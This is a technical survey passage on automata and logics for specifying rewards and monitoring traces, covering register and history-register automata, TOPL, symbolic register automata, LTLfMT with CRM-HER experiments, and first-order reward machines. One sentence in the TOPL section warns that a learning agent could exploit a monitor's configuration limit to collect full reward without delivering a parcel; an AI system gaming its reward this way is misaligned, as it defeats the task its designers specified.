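The automata in *History-Register Automata* (Grigore and Tzevelekos, 2012) have registers and a fixed number of histories, each of which can hold any finite set of identities. Grigore and Tzevelekos call both registers and histories "places".

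A transition has a label (X, X′), where X and X′ are sets of places. It accepts an identity stored in exactly the places in X and moves it to exactly the places in X′. For example, a transition labelled (∅, {1}) accepts an identity that is not stored anywhere and adds it to history 1. Another kind of transition empties a specified set of places without reading an event.

The delivery task needs one history for the pending objects and four transitions, all in a single state:

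| Event | Identity is pending? | Label | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick | no | (∅, {1}) | add it |
| pick | yes | ({1}, {1}) | no change |
| deliver | yes | ({1}, ∅) | remove it |
| deliver | no | (∅, ∅) | no change |

Only one row can apply to any event, so the machine is deterministic. On pick(a) pick(b) deliver(a) deliver(a), its history goes from ∅ to {a}, {a, b} and {b}, then stays {b} after the second delivery of a.

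(In the formal definition, the automaton reads only identities. Grigore and Tzevelekos represent an event name such as "pick" as a special identity that stays in a register permanently.)

The machine above stores the right information, but a history-register automaton accepts if it ends in an accepting state, whatever its histories contain. Because this machine has only one state, it cannot accept when its history is ∅ and reject when it is {b}.

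Adding states or nondeterminism does not solve this. Grigore and Tzevelekos show this for a similar requirement, that every identity occurs exactly twice, and the same argument works here. Suppose a history-register automaton accepted exactly the delivery task. First replace its registers with extra histories, using their general construction. Then let the agent pick up more distinct objects than the resulting machine has states, and deliver them all. The machine must visit some state twice during the pickups, so it can repeat this loop while the agent picks up additional new objects. These objects only add identities to the histories, so they cannot block any later transition. The machine can therefore follow the same path through the same number of deliveries and accept, even though the agent has picked up more objects than it has delivered.

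The solution is to test whether the history is empty when the event "end" arrives. This test is easy for a program that holds the set in memory, but it makes the automata harder to analyse. Grigore and Tzevelekos note that if an automaton with resets could also check where its identities are at the end, whether it accepts at least one trace would be undecidable.

Class memory automata, an earlier model, include such a check and have no resets. For every identity, they store the state they entered when they last read it, and they accept only if all these states are acceptable. This suits the delivery task because an object is pending exactly when its most recent event is a pickup. The machine enters one state on every "pick" and another on every "deliver", and only the second is acceptable. Unlike the history of pending objects, this memory also keeps an entry for every delivered object.

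### Which questions an algorithm can answer

All these machines can check a single finished trace. Before any agent runs, a designer may also want to test a specification for emptiness, universality or inclusion. Emptiness means that the automaton accepts no trace, so the agent can never earn the reward. Universality means that it accepts every trace, so the reward is automatic. Inclusion means that every trace that satisfies one specification also satisfies another, and inclusion in both directions shows that a rewritten specification still describes the same task.

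For register automata that read a finite trace once from left to right, the answers are:

| Automaton | Emptiness | Universality | Inclusion | Closed under complement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | decidable | decidable | decidable | yes |
| Nondeterministic, 1 register | decidable | decidable | decidable | no |
| Nondeterministic, 2 or more | decidable | undecidable | undecidable | no |
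| Universal, 1 register | decidable | decidable | decidable | no |
| Universal, 2 or more | undecidable | decidable | undecidable | no |
| Alternating, 1 register | decidable | decidable | decidable | yes |
| Alternating, 2 or more | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | yes |

The inclusion column compares two automata of the same kind. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every automaton in that row, though the question may be easy to answer for a particular one.

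Kaminski and Francez proved that emptiness is decidable for nondeterministic automata, and that inclusion is decidable if the automaton with the larger set of traces has only one register. Neven, Schwentick and Vianu answered some of the questions Kaminski and Francez left open in *Finite state machines for strings over infinite alphabets* (2004). Demri and Lazić credit Neven, Schwentick and Vianu with the proof that universality is undecidable for nondeterministic automata, and show that it is undecidable even with two registers.

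The remaining entries follow from Demri and Lazić's results on emptiness and complement. For example, a nondeterministic automaton accepts every trace exactly when the universal automaton for its complement accepts none. For deterministic automata, inclusion reduces to emptiness, since one can intersect the first automaton with the complement of the second and check whether the result accepts any trace.

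Emptiness for nondeterministic automata is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can solve it with memory polynomial in the automaton's size. For universal and alternating automata with one register, which can express the delivery task, Demri and Lazić prove that emptiness is decidable on finite traces but not primitive recursive, so the worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. On infinite traces, the problem is undecidable even with one register.

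For history-register automata, emptiness is PSPACE-complete with one history and EXPSPACE-complete with several histories but no resets. With several histories and resets, it is decidable but again not primitive recursive. Universality is undecidable. The machine for the pending set has one history and no resets, but it also tests whether that history is empty, which these bounds do not cover.

Finite automata have many equivalent definitions, but this equivalence is lost when the alphabet is infinite. *The single-use restriction for register automata and transducers over infinite alphabets* (2024) lists four natural generalisations, including register automata that read in one direction and those that can also move backwards, and no two of the four are equivalent. A result about one kind of register automaton may therefore not hold for another.

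### Monitoring Java programs with register automata

*Runtime Verification Based on Register Automata* (Grigore, Distefano and colleagues, 2012) presents a monitoring tool for Java built on this theory. Specifications in its language, the Temporal Object Property Language (TOPL), describe violations as lists of transitions from a state "start" to a state "error". An uppercase variable such as X stores a value, a lowercase x matches the stored value, and !x matches any other value.

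The delivery task needs four transitions:

- "start" has a loop that accepts any event, so the monitor can keep looking for pickups.
- pick(X) leads from "start" to "owed" and stores the object.
- deliver(x) leads from "owed" to "done".
- "end" leads from "owed" to "error".

An event that matches no transition leaves the configuration unchanged. The monitor keeps a set of all configurations the automaton could be in, so it follows every pickup instead of selecting one. After pick(a) pick(b) deliver(a), this set contains "start", "done" for a and "owed" for b. The event "end" then takes the configuration for b to "error".

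A monitor can also overwrite its registers during a run, which Grigore and colleagues consider the main advantage over slicing. One of their examples is a rule that untrusted text from a web form must not reach a sensitive method without first passing through a cleaning method. A program may join the text to other strings many times, creating a new untrusted object each time. The monitor follows the chain by replacing the stored object with the new one at each step.

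A warehouse needs the same mechanism if workers move goods from one box to another. When repack(a, b) occurs, the obligation to deliver a becomes an obligation to deliver b. A self-loop on "owed" labelled repack(x, X) checks that the first box is the stored one and then stores the second. A single register is enough for a chain of repackings of any length. Trace slicing would need a separate parameter for every box in the chain, because each monitor's binding is fixed.

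Events in TOPL can carry several values, but Grigore and colleagues prove that this makes the automata no more expressive than ordinary register automata. The limits on decidability for register automata therefore apply to TOPL too. They point out that no algorithm can check in general whether a rewritten TOPL specification is equivalent to the original.

They tested the tool on the DaCapo benchmark programs. Monitoring slows down as the set of configurations grows, so the user can limit its size. These are the running times in seconds for the rule that a program must not use an iterator after modifying its collection:

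| Program | Unmonitored | At most 3 configurations | At most 10 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunflow | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| eclipse | 17.4 | 30.9 | 41.7 |
| pmd | 3.1 | 93.5 | 240.3 |
| avrora | 8.1 | 163.3 | 323.1 |

With the limit of ten, pmd took 78 times as long as without monitoring. In Roşu and Chen's measurements, it took only 2.6 times as long when JavaMOP monitored a similar rule. The two experiments used different computers, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Grigore and colleagues say that they had not optimised their tool. It used negligible extra memory, and the tests exposed a previously unknown concurrency bug in DaCapo.

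The limit makes the monitor miss some violations, although every violation it reports is real. That compromise is reasonable for finding bugs but poor for computing rewards. If the monitor could follow only three parcels, an agent could pick up a fourth, never deliver it and still receive the full reward. A learning algorithm might well find and exploit this.

### Learning the automaton from examples

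Instead of writing a register automaton by hand, a designer could try to infer it from traces. *The Learnability of Simple Deterministic Finite-Memory Automata* (Sakamoto, 1996) proves that this is possible for a subclass of deterministic register automata if the learner can make membership and equivalence queries. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular trace is acceptable. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton and asks whether it is correct, and if it isn't, receives a trace on which it is wrong.

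A simulator that reports whether an episode succeeded can answer membership queries. Equivalence queries are harder to answer, because a finite set of test traces may miss one that reveals a mistake. *Combining Black-Box and White-Box Techniques for Learning Register Automata* (2019), which *Pumping Constants for Infinite Alphabets* (2026) cites, supplements queries about a system's behaviour with information from its code.

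A learner for deterministic register automata could in principle find the three-state machine for a carrying capacity of one, but it could never finish learning the general delivery task, because its search space contains no correct automaton. For any proposed automaton with k registers, some trace with k + 1 pending objects, or a longer trace, refutes it. To learn the general task, the learner would have to search a class that includes universal branching or stored sets.

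## Symbolic automata and rewards written in temporal logic modulo theories

A register automaton can check whether two events concern the same parcel, but not whether a parcel weighs less than 10 kg, because it can only test for equality. A symbolic automaton can test weights, positions and other data on its transitions, but it stores only its current state, so it cannot check whether two events concern the same parcel.

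### Predicates in place of a list of events

*The power of symbolic automata and transducers* (D'Antoni and Veanes, 2017) defines a symbolic automaton as a tuple ⟨𝒜, Q, q₀, F, Δ⟩. As in an ordinary automaton, Q is a finite set of states, q₀ is the initial state, and F is the set of final states. Δ is a finite set of transitions (q, φ, q′), where the guard φ is a predicate that an event must satisfy for the transition to apply.

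The new component 𝒜 is an effective Boolean algebra. It consists of a possibly infinite domain of events, a set of predicates closed under "and", "or" and "not", and a procedure that decides whether some event satisfies a given predicate.

Suppose each event has a name, a parcel number and a weight. The rule that the agent may pick up only parcels below 10 kg needs two states, "fine" and "failed". The automaton moves from "fine" to "failed" on any event that satisfies name = pick ∧ weight ≥ 10, and otherwise stays in its current state. These few transitions cover infinitely many weights and parcel numbers. An ordinary reward machine could enforce the same rule, but someone would have to program the weight test into the labelling function.

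Like finite automata, symbolic automata can always be made deterministic, are closed under complement and intersection, and have decidable emptiness and equivalence. Most kinds of register automata lack at least one of these properties. *Symbolic Automata*, by Veanes, Ball and colleagues, extends the theory to infinite traces.

### Why "the same object as before" is impossible

An automaton has finitely many transitions, so it uses finitely many predicates. D'Antoni and Veanes give an example with two predicates on integers, "positive" and "odd". These divide the integers into four classes, such as "positive and odd" and "positive and even", and the formulas that describe the classes are called minterms. Both 1 and 3 are in the class "positive and odd", so replacing a 1 with a 3 anywhere in the input never changes the verdict.

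This argument rules out the delivery task. An automaton with k predicates has at most 2^k minterms. Among 2^k + 1 objects, there must be two, a and b, whose delivery events satisfy the same minterm. The automaton therefore gives the same verdict on these two traces:

- pick(a) deliver(a)
- pick(a) deliver(b)

Only the first satisfies the task. With ten predicates, 1,025 objects are enough to guarantee a mistake.

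The agent holds only one object in both traces, so symbolic automata cannot express even the variant with a carrying capacity of one, for which a single register is enough. But they can treat a particular parcel differently from all others, because "number = 4711" is an allowed predicate.

One extension lets a transition read several consecutive events and compare them. A transition could read pick(x) and deliver(y) together and require x = y, so that each delivery must come immediately after its pickup. But it can't compare a pickup with a delivery that may come any number of steps later. D'Antoni and Veanes also report that this extension makes it undecidable whether two automata are equivalent and whether they accept any trace in common.

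### Symbolic register automata

D'Antoni, Ferreira and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Register Automata*, combine predicates with registers. A transition has the form φ/E, I, U, where φ is a predicate and E, I and U are sets of registers. The automaton can take the transition on a value if

- the value satisfies φ;
- every register in E contains this value;
- no register in I contains it.

It then stores the value in every register in U.

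These automata compare whole values, so a warehouse trace has to separate an event's name from its data. Suppose the trace first gives the name, "pick" or "deliver", and then a record with the parcel's number and weight. An automaton with one register r can then require the agent to carry one parcel at a time, each below 10 kg:

| State | Value read | Test on r | Store in r? | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
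| empty | "pick" | none | no | picking |
| picking | record with weight < 10 | none | yes | carrying |
| carrying | "deliver" | none | no | delivering |
| delivering | any record | equal | no | empty |
| delivering | any record | different | no | carrying |

Anything else leads to "failed". The rule needs both the weight test and the memory, so neither a symbolic automaton nor a register automaton could enforce it alone.

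The combination makes it harder to check whether a specification is satisfiable. In one of D'Antoni and colleagues' examples, the first transition stores a non-zero number divisible by 3. The second requires the same number again and requires it to be divisible by 5 and between 0 and 10. Each predicate is satisfiable, but no number satisfies both, so the automaton accepts nothing. Their algorithm detects this by splitting all predicates into minterms and recording in each state which minterm the value in each register satisfies. It can then delete transitions that no stored value could trigger.

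This method decides emptiness for all symbolic register automata, and inclusion and equivalence for deterministic ones. Equivalence is undecidable for nondeterministic ones, as it already is for ordinary register automata.

D'Antoni and colleagues tested the model on regular expressions that require part of a text to repeat. One family of expressions checks whether IP addresses match in a given number of positions. These are the sizes of the equivalent automata:

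| Matching positions | States with registers | Registers | States without registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 3 | 4,013 |
| 3 | 44 | 4 | 39,113 |
| 4 | 44 | 5 | 372,113 |
| 6 | 44 | 7 | did not fit in memory |

Without registers, the automaton has to encode every possible stored value in its states, so each further digit makes it about ten times as large. The smaller automata processed texts of tens of millions of characters in under ten seconds, and were on average 50 times as fast as Java's standard library. Checking them for emptiness was much slower. It took 0.1 seconds for two positions, 1.3 for three and 18.4 for four, and did not finish for six.

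Symbolic register automata still cannot express the general delivery task. The proof for ordinary register automata also applies to them, because infinitely many parcels must satisfy the same minterm, and an automaton can distinguish these parcels only by using its registers.

These automata compare stored values only for equality, so they also cannot check that each bid in an auction exceeds the last, which a quantified event automaton can do. D'Antoni and colleagues chose this restriction because register automata with unrestricted linear arithmetic can simulate a two-counter machine, which makes their emptiness problem undecidable.

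### A temporal logic with data

*Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces* (Geatti, Gianola and Gigante, 2022) introduced LTLfMT, which combines data predicates with temporal operators by replacing the propositions of LTLf with first-order formulas. A theory fixes what the symbols in these formulas mean. In linear integer arithmetic, for example, variables stand for integers, and formulas can add and compare them but not multiply them together.

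The grammar has four layers:

- Terms: t ::= v | w | c | f(t₁, …, tₖ) | next(v) | wnext(v)
- Atoms: α ::= p(t₁, …, tₖ)
- First-order formulas: λ ::= α | ¬α | λ₁ ∨ λ₂ | λ₁ ∧ λ₂ | ∃w λ | ∀w λ
- Temporal formulas: φ ::= ⊤ | λ | φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | ○φ | ○̃φ | φ₁ U φ₂ | φ₁ R φ₂

Here v is a variable whose value can change at each step (such as the robot's position), w is a quantified variable, c is a constant, f is a function and p is a predicate. The weak operator ○̃φ is like ○φ but is also true at the last step. The "release" formula φ₁ R φ₂ is true if φ₂ holds up to and including the first step where φ₁ holds, or to the end of the trace if φ₁ never does. The operators □ and ◇ are abbreviations, as in LTLf.

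The weight rule becomes □(e = pick → weight < 10), where e is the name of the current event. Geatti and colleagues give a quantified example, □∃w (x = w + w), which requires x to be even at every step.

Quantifiers occur only in the third layer and temporal operators only in the fourth, so a formula can place a quantifier inside □, as in the last example, but cannot place □ inside a quantifier. Quantifiers in LTLfMT range over the theory's whole domain, which may be infinite, whereas those in quantified event automata range only over values that have appeared in the trace.

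### Lookahead and undecidability

The lookahead term next(v) and its weak form wnext(v) give the value of v at the following step. For instance, the formula x = 0 ∧ ((next(x) = x + 1) U x = 42) describes a counter that rises from 0 to 42. At the last step of the trace, which has no following step, an atom containing next(v) is false, while an atom whose only lookahead terms are weak is true.

Lookahead makes the logic strong enough to describe the execution of a computer program. Faella and Parlato, in *A Unified Automata-Theoretic Approach to LTLf Modulo Theories*, prove undecidability by reduction from machines with two counters, which are as powerful as general computers. Suppose line 3 of such a machine's program adds 1 to the first counter and continues at line 4. One formula can describe this instruction:

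□(line = 3 → (wnext(line) = 4 ∧ wnext(c₁) = c₁ + 1 ∧ wnext(c₂) = c₂))

The specification needs one such formula for each instruction, another for the starting values, and ◇(line = halt). Some finite trace satisfies all of them exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that decides satisfiability for every LTLfMT formula would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

If the underlying theory is decidable, LTLfMT is still semi-decidable. A program can search for satisfying traces of length one, two, three and so on, and will find one if it exists, but if none exists, the search may never end. BLACK, the tool of Geatti and colleagues, failed to show within ten minutes that □(x > 3) ∧ ◇(x < 2) is unsatisfiable. Faella and Parlato's method, which translates the formula into an automaton and then into logical rules for a solver, showed this in less than a second. But no method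 can succeed on every formula. *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories* (Geatti, Gianola and colleagues, 2023) identifies a condition called finite memory under which an improved version of the search always terminates.

Undecidability alone would not prevent rewards from being computed, because a reward depends only on whether the trace that occurred satisfies the formula. Faella and Parlato's automaton can evaluate formulas that look up to N steps ahead by storing the last N observations. The difficulty for reinforcement learning is that the agent would have to observe this stored data as well as one of finitely many machine states.

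### From a formula to a reward machine

In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Lasca and colleagues (2026) use LTLfMT to specify rewards but remove both lookahead terms from the grammar. They argue that the first-order layer should describe only what the agent can observe at the current step, and that the temporal operators are enough to order subtasks. They consider lookahead on variables neither natural nor useful for this purpose.

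Without lookahead, the first-order formulas at different steps are independent of each other. Geatti and colleagues had already proved that replacing them with propositions then leaves a language that ordinary LTLf can define. Their proof did not give a practical construction, so Olivieri and colleagues provide one:

1. Replace each atom that has no quantified variables with its own propositional letter, then do the same for each remaining first-order formula. The result is an LTLf formula.
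2. Translate this formula into a finite automaton with existing software.
3. At each environment step, use a solver to determine which letters are true, and pass these letters to the automaton.

The solver in step 3 is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a general program for deciding formulas about numbers, arrays and other data. It replaces the labelling function. The automaton is then a simple reward machine that gives a reward when the trace satisfies the formula, and the agent observes the product state as usual.

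One of Olivieri and colleagues' examples is a warehouse robot that must find a particular object, H123, and check that it weighs less than 10. With invented coordinates and a destination added, the task could be:

◇((x − 2)² + (y − 3)² < 1 ∧ i = H123 ∧ weight < 10 ∧ ○◇((x − 8)² + (y − 3)² < 1))

The first step replaces the four atoms with letters and gives ◇(p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ p₃ ∧ ○◇p₄). The automaton needs three states, u₀, u₁ and "accepted":

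| Position | Object i | Weight | True letters | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | none | 0 | p₃ | u₀ |
| (2, 3.5) | H123 | 8 | p₁, p₂, p₃ | u₁ |
| (5, 3) | H123 | 8 | p₂, p₃ | u₁ |
| (8, 3) | H123 | 8 | p₂, p₃, p₄ | accepted |

The programmer writes the formula and does not need to code a separate test for each proposition. In this example the solver only has to substitute known numbers into inequalities, which a few lines of code could also do. Quantified formulas are harder, but for real arithmetic a standard procedure can first convert them into equivalent formulas without quantifiers. If quantifiers make the chosen theory undecidable, Olivieri and colleagues suggest leaving them out.

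The method also assumes that the environment state contains variables such as the object's number and weight. If the agent sees only camera images, someone has to build a system that extracts these values.

### The delivery task in LTLfMT

Let e be the name of the current event and i the object's identity. The obvious formula for the delivery task is

∀w □((e = pick ∧ i = w) → ◇(e = deliver ∧ i = w))

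The grammar does not allow it, because ∀w contains temporal operators. A legal version has to close each quantifier within a single step:

□(∃w (e = pick ∧ i = w) → ◇∃w (e = deliver ∧ i = w))

The two occurrences of w are now unrelated, so this formula requires only that every pickup is followed by a delivery of any object. It accepts pick(a) pick(b) deliver(a), although b has not been delivered.

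No other formula in the fragment can solve the problem if the environment state shows only the current event. Replacing each letter in the translated automaton with the formula it stands for gives a symbolic automaton, so the minterm argument applies. A formula with m letters can distinguish at most 2^m kinds of step, so if there are more than 2^m objects, it cannot distinguish the deliveries of at least two of them.

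Restoring lookahead would not help either. Suppose the agent picks up an object, does nothing for N steps and then delivers it. An automaton that stores only the last N observations no longer stores the pickup when the delivery happens. Its finite part is in the same state for at least two of the infinitely many possible objects, so it cannot check whether the delivered object is the one the agent picked up.

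With a known list of objects, the programmer can write a separate condition for each, such as □((e = pick ∧ i = H123) → ◇(e = deliver ∧ i = H123)). In Olivieri and colleagues' warehouse example, the identities come from a given set. But with n objects this again requires 2^n machine states, as in the ordinary reward machine, and an object outside the list has no condition.

### Keeping the record in the environment

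The fragment can express the task if the environment keeps the necessary record. Suppose the state includes two arrays, "picked" and "delivered", which store true or false for every identity. A single formula then works for any number of objects:

□(end → ∀w (picked[w] → delivered[w]))

The quantifier now compares two entries in the same environment state, so it does not have to connect different steps. The translation needs just one letter for "end" and one for the quantified formula:

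| Event | Objects marked picked | Objects marked delivered | Quantified formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | none | true |
| pick(a) | a | none | false |
| pick(b) | a, b | none | false |
| deliver(a) | a, b | a | false |
| deliver(b) | a, b | a, b | true |

The arrays have to be variables because LTLfMT fixes the meaning of predicates for the whole trace, so a predicate Picked(w) could not become true halfway through. The environment must clear delivered[a] if the agent picks up object a again; otherwise the formula would treat the second pickup as already delivered. It should also ignore deliveries of objects that are not pending.

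In this solution, the environment already stores the relevant history, and the temporal logic formula only checks it at the end. Someone must program the rules for updating the arrays, which is much the same manual work that the method was meant to remove from the labelling function. The solution also doesn't make the agent's learning problem any smaller, which is true of any inventory kept in the environment state.

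### Reward machines whose guards read the state

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) also does without a hand-written labelling function, but it starts from the reward machine instead of a temporal formula. Each transition has a reward and a formula of linear real arithmetic that tests the environment state directly, so different stages of a task can have different rewards. In one example, a robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the first office, 2 for reaching the second and 10 for returning to its starting point.

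Their algorithm QSRM learns a policy for a given machine. It keeps one table of values per machine state and updates every table after each real step, much as CRM does. Krug and Neider prove that it converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

A second algorithm, LSRM, learns the machine as well as the policy. It starts with a one-state machine and compares the machine's rewards with those from the environment. When they differ, it adds the episode to a set of counterexamples, infers a new machine that agrees with all of them, and starts learning the policy again. In one version the user supplies the possible guards, and in another only templates for them.

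These machines have finitely many states and no registers, so for the delivery task they too would need the environment state to include an inventory. Krug and Neider contrast them with an earlier design by Zhou and Li, also called symbolic reward machines, in which guards can depend on the entire trajectory. Such a guard could test whether the agent has delivered everything it picked up. Krug and Neider object that a reward function with access to the whole trajectory does not, in theory, need a machine. The product state would also no longer be enough to determine the reward.

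### Hindsight replay for rare rewards

If the agent receives a reward only when it satisfies a whole formula, it may never find that reward by chance. Olivieri and colleagues address this by combining CRM with hindsight experience replay (HER), which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017. After a failed episode, HER stores a copy of it with the goal replaced by a state the agent reached. The copy counts as a success, so the agent learns how to reach that state, and a neural network can generalise from reaching that state to reaching the real goal.

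HER needs goals that it can change. An LTLfMT formula includes the goal's coordinates as constants, whereas a proposition such as "at the parking spot" leaves them inside the labelling function. One of the test tasks ends with the condition (x − a)² + (y − b)² < 0.03², where the real goal is a = 0.2 and b = 0.08. If the car stops at (0.1, 0.05), HER can set a = 0.1 and b = 0.05.

The goal must also include the automaton's state, because reaching the right place before completing the earlier stages earns no reward. Olivieri and colleagues define the goal as a product state ⟨s, q⟩, where q is one transition away from acceptance and s is an environment state that triggers that transition. For the artificial goals, they use the last product state of each trajectory.

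Suppose the car should pass a checkpoint before parking, but misses it and stops near the parking spot. HER alone can teach the agent only how to reach that position when it has not yet passed the checkpoint. CRM adds a copy of the episode in which the automaton starts in the state that follows the checkpoint, and HER can then turn this copy into an example of finishing the task. The combined method, CRM-HER, generates 2|Q| artificial experiences for each real one, where |Q| is the number of automaton states.

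### The Parking experiments

Olivieri and colleagues tested four methods in Parking, a simulated car park where the agent controls the throttle and steering. The methods were plain deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, and DDPG with CRM, HER or CRM-HER. They trained each method 20 times per task and measured the share of test episodes in which the car completed the task in time.

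| Task | Requirement | Training steps | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| task 1 | pass one checkpoint, then reach a position | 200,000 | CRM was about as good as the best method |
| task 2 | pass two checkpoints in either order, then reach a position | 200,000 | CRM was about as good as the best method |
| parking 1 | pass one checkpoint, then park at the correct angle | 600,000 | CRM fell behind both methods with HER |
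| parking 2 | pass two checkpoints in either order, then park at the correct angle | 600,000 | only CRM-HER learned a successful policy |

Plain DDPG failed completely on both parking tasks. CRM helped most when the automaton was complicated but the final goal was easy to find, while HER alone gave mixed results. The paper is slightly inconsistent about parking 2, which it also lists among the tasks where HER alone performed well. According to the extended version, Olivieri and colleagues raised the batch size for this task from 256 to 1,024 because the algorithms did not otherwise learn a meaningful policy.

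They also tested three tasks with Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. No method consistently had the highest success rate on these tasks, although CRM-HER learned faster on two of them.

All four methods learned from the same kind of automaton, so the experiments compare ways of reusing experience. They do not test whether LTLfMT gives better results than a hand-written labelling function. They also provide little evidence about tasks with arbitrary objects. The Parking formulas use only the car's position and orientation, the Reacher formulas use only the position of the arm's hand, and none contains a quantifier or an object's identity. The car's state was always a vector of six numbers rather than an inventory that changes in size.

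## First-order reward machines: quantified conditions on transitions

The Parking tasks mention no objects, but many tasks, such as "visit every yellow checkpoint", concern a group of them. An ordinary reward machine has to refer to each checkpoint separately. In a first-order reward machine (FORM), which Ardon and colleagues introduced in 2025, a single transition can have a condition about "all yellow checkpoints" or "some blue checkpoint". An agent can learn such a machine from its experience.

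### The language and the buffer

The language of a FORM has a signature ⟨C, K⟩. C is a set of constants, which name objects, and K is a set of predicates, such as "yellow" and "blue". The atomic formulas are

- propositions, which are predicates without arguments, such as "goal";
- ground atoms, which apply a predicate to constants, such as blue(o4);
- quantified atoms, such as ∀X.yellow(X) and ∃X.blue(X).

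Larger formulas combine these with "not", "and" and "or". Each quantifier covers exactly one atom, so two atoms cannot share a variable. For example, ∀X.(pick(X) → deliver(X)) is not in the language.

The Herbrand base of the language, written HB, is the set of all propositions and ground atoms. It replaces the list of propositions in an ordinary reward machine. At each step, the labelling function returns the members of HB that the agent observes, such as {yellow(o0)} when the agent steps on yellow checkpoint 0.

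A FORM is a tuple ⟨U, HB, u₀, u_A, u_R, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where u_A is an accepting state, u_R is a rejecting state, and δᵣ gives a reward for each pair of states. The transition function is δᵤ: U × O* → U × O*, where O is the set of possible observations. It takes a machine state and a buffer, which is a list of past observations, and updates both. The machine needs the buffer because the agent stands on only one checkpoint at a time and so never observes all the yellow checkpoints in the same step.

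At each step, δᵤ does the following:

1. It appends the new observation to the buffer.
2. It checks the formula on each transition out of the current state.
3. If a formula is true, it moves to the new state and empties the buffer. Otherwise it stays where it is and keeps the buffer.

A proposition or ground atom is true if the latest observation contains it. The atom ∃X.blue(X) is true if the latest observation contains some blue checkpoint. The atom ∀X.yellow(X) is true if every yellow checkpoint occurs somewhere in the buffer, which goes back to the moment the machine entered its current state. Because only ∀ takes earlier observations into account, ∀ and ∃ atoms can have combinations of truth values that ordinary logic rules out. If the agent has visited both yellow checkpoints since the machine entered its current state and then steps onto an empty cell, ∀X.yellow(X) is true and ∃X.yellow(X)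 is false.

Taken literally, the definition lets X stand for every constant, so ∀X.yellow(X) would also require yellow(o4), even though checkpoint 4 is blue. The examples and code of Ardon and colleagues instead use a narrower list for each predicate, containing only the objects with that property.

### "All yellow, then any blue", step by step

The grid world in the paper has twelve checkpoints, two of each colour, and a goal in one corner. Checkpoints 0 and 1 are yellow, and 4 and 5 are blue. The agent must visit all yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal. The FORM has three transitions:

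- from u₀ to u₁ on ∀X.yellow(X);
- from u₁ to u₂ on ∃X.blue(X);
- from u₂ to u_A on "goal", with a reward of 1.

Here is a run in which the agent visits a blue checkpoint too early:

| Step | Observation | Buffer when δᵤ checks it | True formula | State afterwards | Buffer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellow(o0) | yellow(o0) | none | u₀ | kept |
| 2 | blue(o4) | yellow(o0), blue(o4) | none | u₀ | kept |
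| 3 | yellow(o1) | yellow(o0), blue(o4), yellow(o1) | ∀X.yellow(X) | u₁ | emptied |
| 4 | yellow(o0) | yellow(o0) | none | u₁ | kept |
| 5 | blue(o4) | yellow(o0), blue(o4) | ∃X.blue(X) | u₂ | emptied |
| 6 | goal | goal | goal | u_A | emptied |

"All yellow" becomes true at step 3, when the buffer contains both yellow checkpoints. The early visit to checkpoint 4 doesn't count, because u₀ has no transition for blue and "some blue" depends only on the latest observation. The agent therefore has to step on a blue checkpoint again at step 5.

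Emptying the buffer matters when two stages both use "all". If the agent had to visit every yellow checkpoint twice, the second round would start from an empty buffer, so visits from the first round would not count toward the second.

### How much smaller the machine becomes

For the same task, the propositional machine of Ardon and colleagues has six states and seven transitions, while the FORM has four states and three transitions. With "some", one formula replaces a separate transition for each blue checkpoint. With "all", the FORM doesn't need a separate state for every set of yellow checkpoints the agent may have visited, as the propositional machine does.

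With m yellow and b blue checkpoints, the propositional machine needs 2^m + 2 states and m × 2^(m−1) + b + 1 transitions. For six yellow checkpoints and two blue ones, it needs 66 states and 195 transitions, while the FORM still has four states and three transitions.

The buffer now holds the information that the missing states would have recorded. Order and repetition in the buffer make no difference to "all", so a program can store just the set of yellow checkpoints seen since the machine entered u₀. That set still has 2^m possible values, so quantifiers shorten the specification without reducing how much the system has to remember.

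### Learning the machine from traces

Ardon and colleagues have the agent learn its machine. They extend a 2021 method by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues that learns ordinary reward machines using ILASP, a system that learns logical rules from examples. ILASP's rules are written in answer set programming (ASP), a logic programming language in which `h :- b, not c` means that h holds if b holds and the program cannot derive c. An ILASP task ⟨B, S_M, E⟩ consists of background rules B, a hypothesis space S_M of rules that the learner may use, and examples E. A solution is a subset of S_M that, together with B, accepts every example.

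A fact `ed(u, u', i)` states that the i-th edge from u to u′ exists. Rules with the head φ̄(u, u′, i, T) state when the machine cannot take that edge at time T. In the propositional machine, the move from u₃ to u₄ on either blue checkpoint has two edges and two rules:

- `φ̄(u3, u4, 0, T) :- not obs(blue(o4), T), step(T)`
- `φ̄(u3, u4, 1, T) :- not obs(blue(o5), T), step(T)`

The first rule blocks edge 0 whenever the agent does not observe checkpoint 4, and the second blocks edge 1 whenever the agent does not observe checkpoint 5. Two edges between the same states therefore act as "or", while two rules for one edge act as "and" because either rule can block it.

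If the learner allows at most k edges between any two states, the hypothesis space for an ordinary machine contains (|U| − 2)(|U| − 1)k possible edges. The factor |U| − 2 is there because edges cannot leave the accepting and rejecting states. Each edge has 2|P| possible rules, one for each observable event and one for its absence, so the number of rules is

(|U| − 2)(|U| − 1) × k × 2|P|

For a FORM, the learner may also use "some p" and "all p", each with or without "not", for every predicate p. This changes the last factor:

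(|U| − 2)(|U| − 1) × k × (2|HB| + 4|K|)

Each edge now has more possible rules, so the saving has to come from |U| and k. Applied to the checkpoint task, with u_R among the states and six colour predicates, the two formulas give:

| Yellow checkpoints | Machine | States | k | Possible edges | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | propositional | 7 | 2 | 60 | 1,560 |
| 2 | FORM | 5 | 1 | 12 | 600 |
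| 6 | propositional | 67 | 2 | 8,580 | 291,720 |
| 6 | FORM | 5 | 1 | 12 | 696 |

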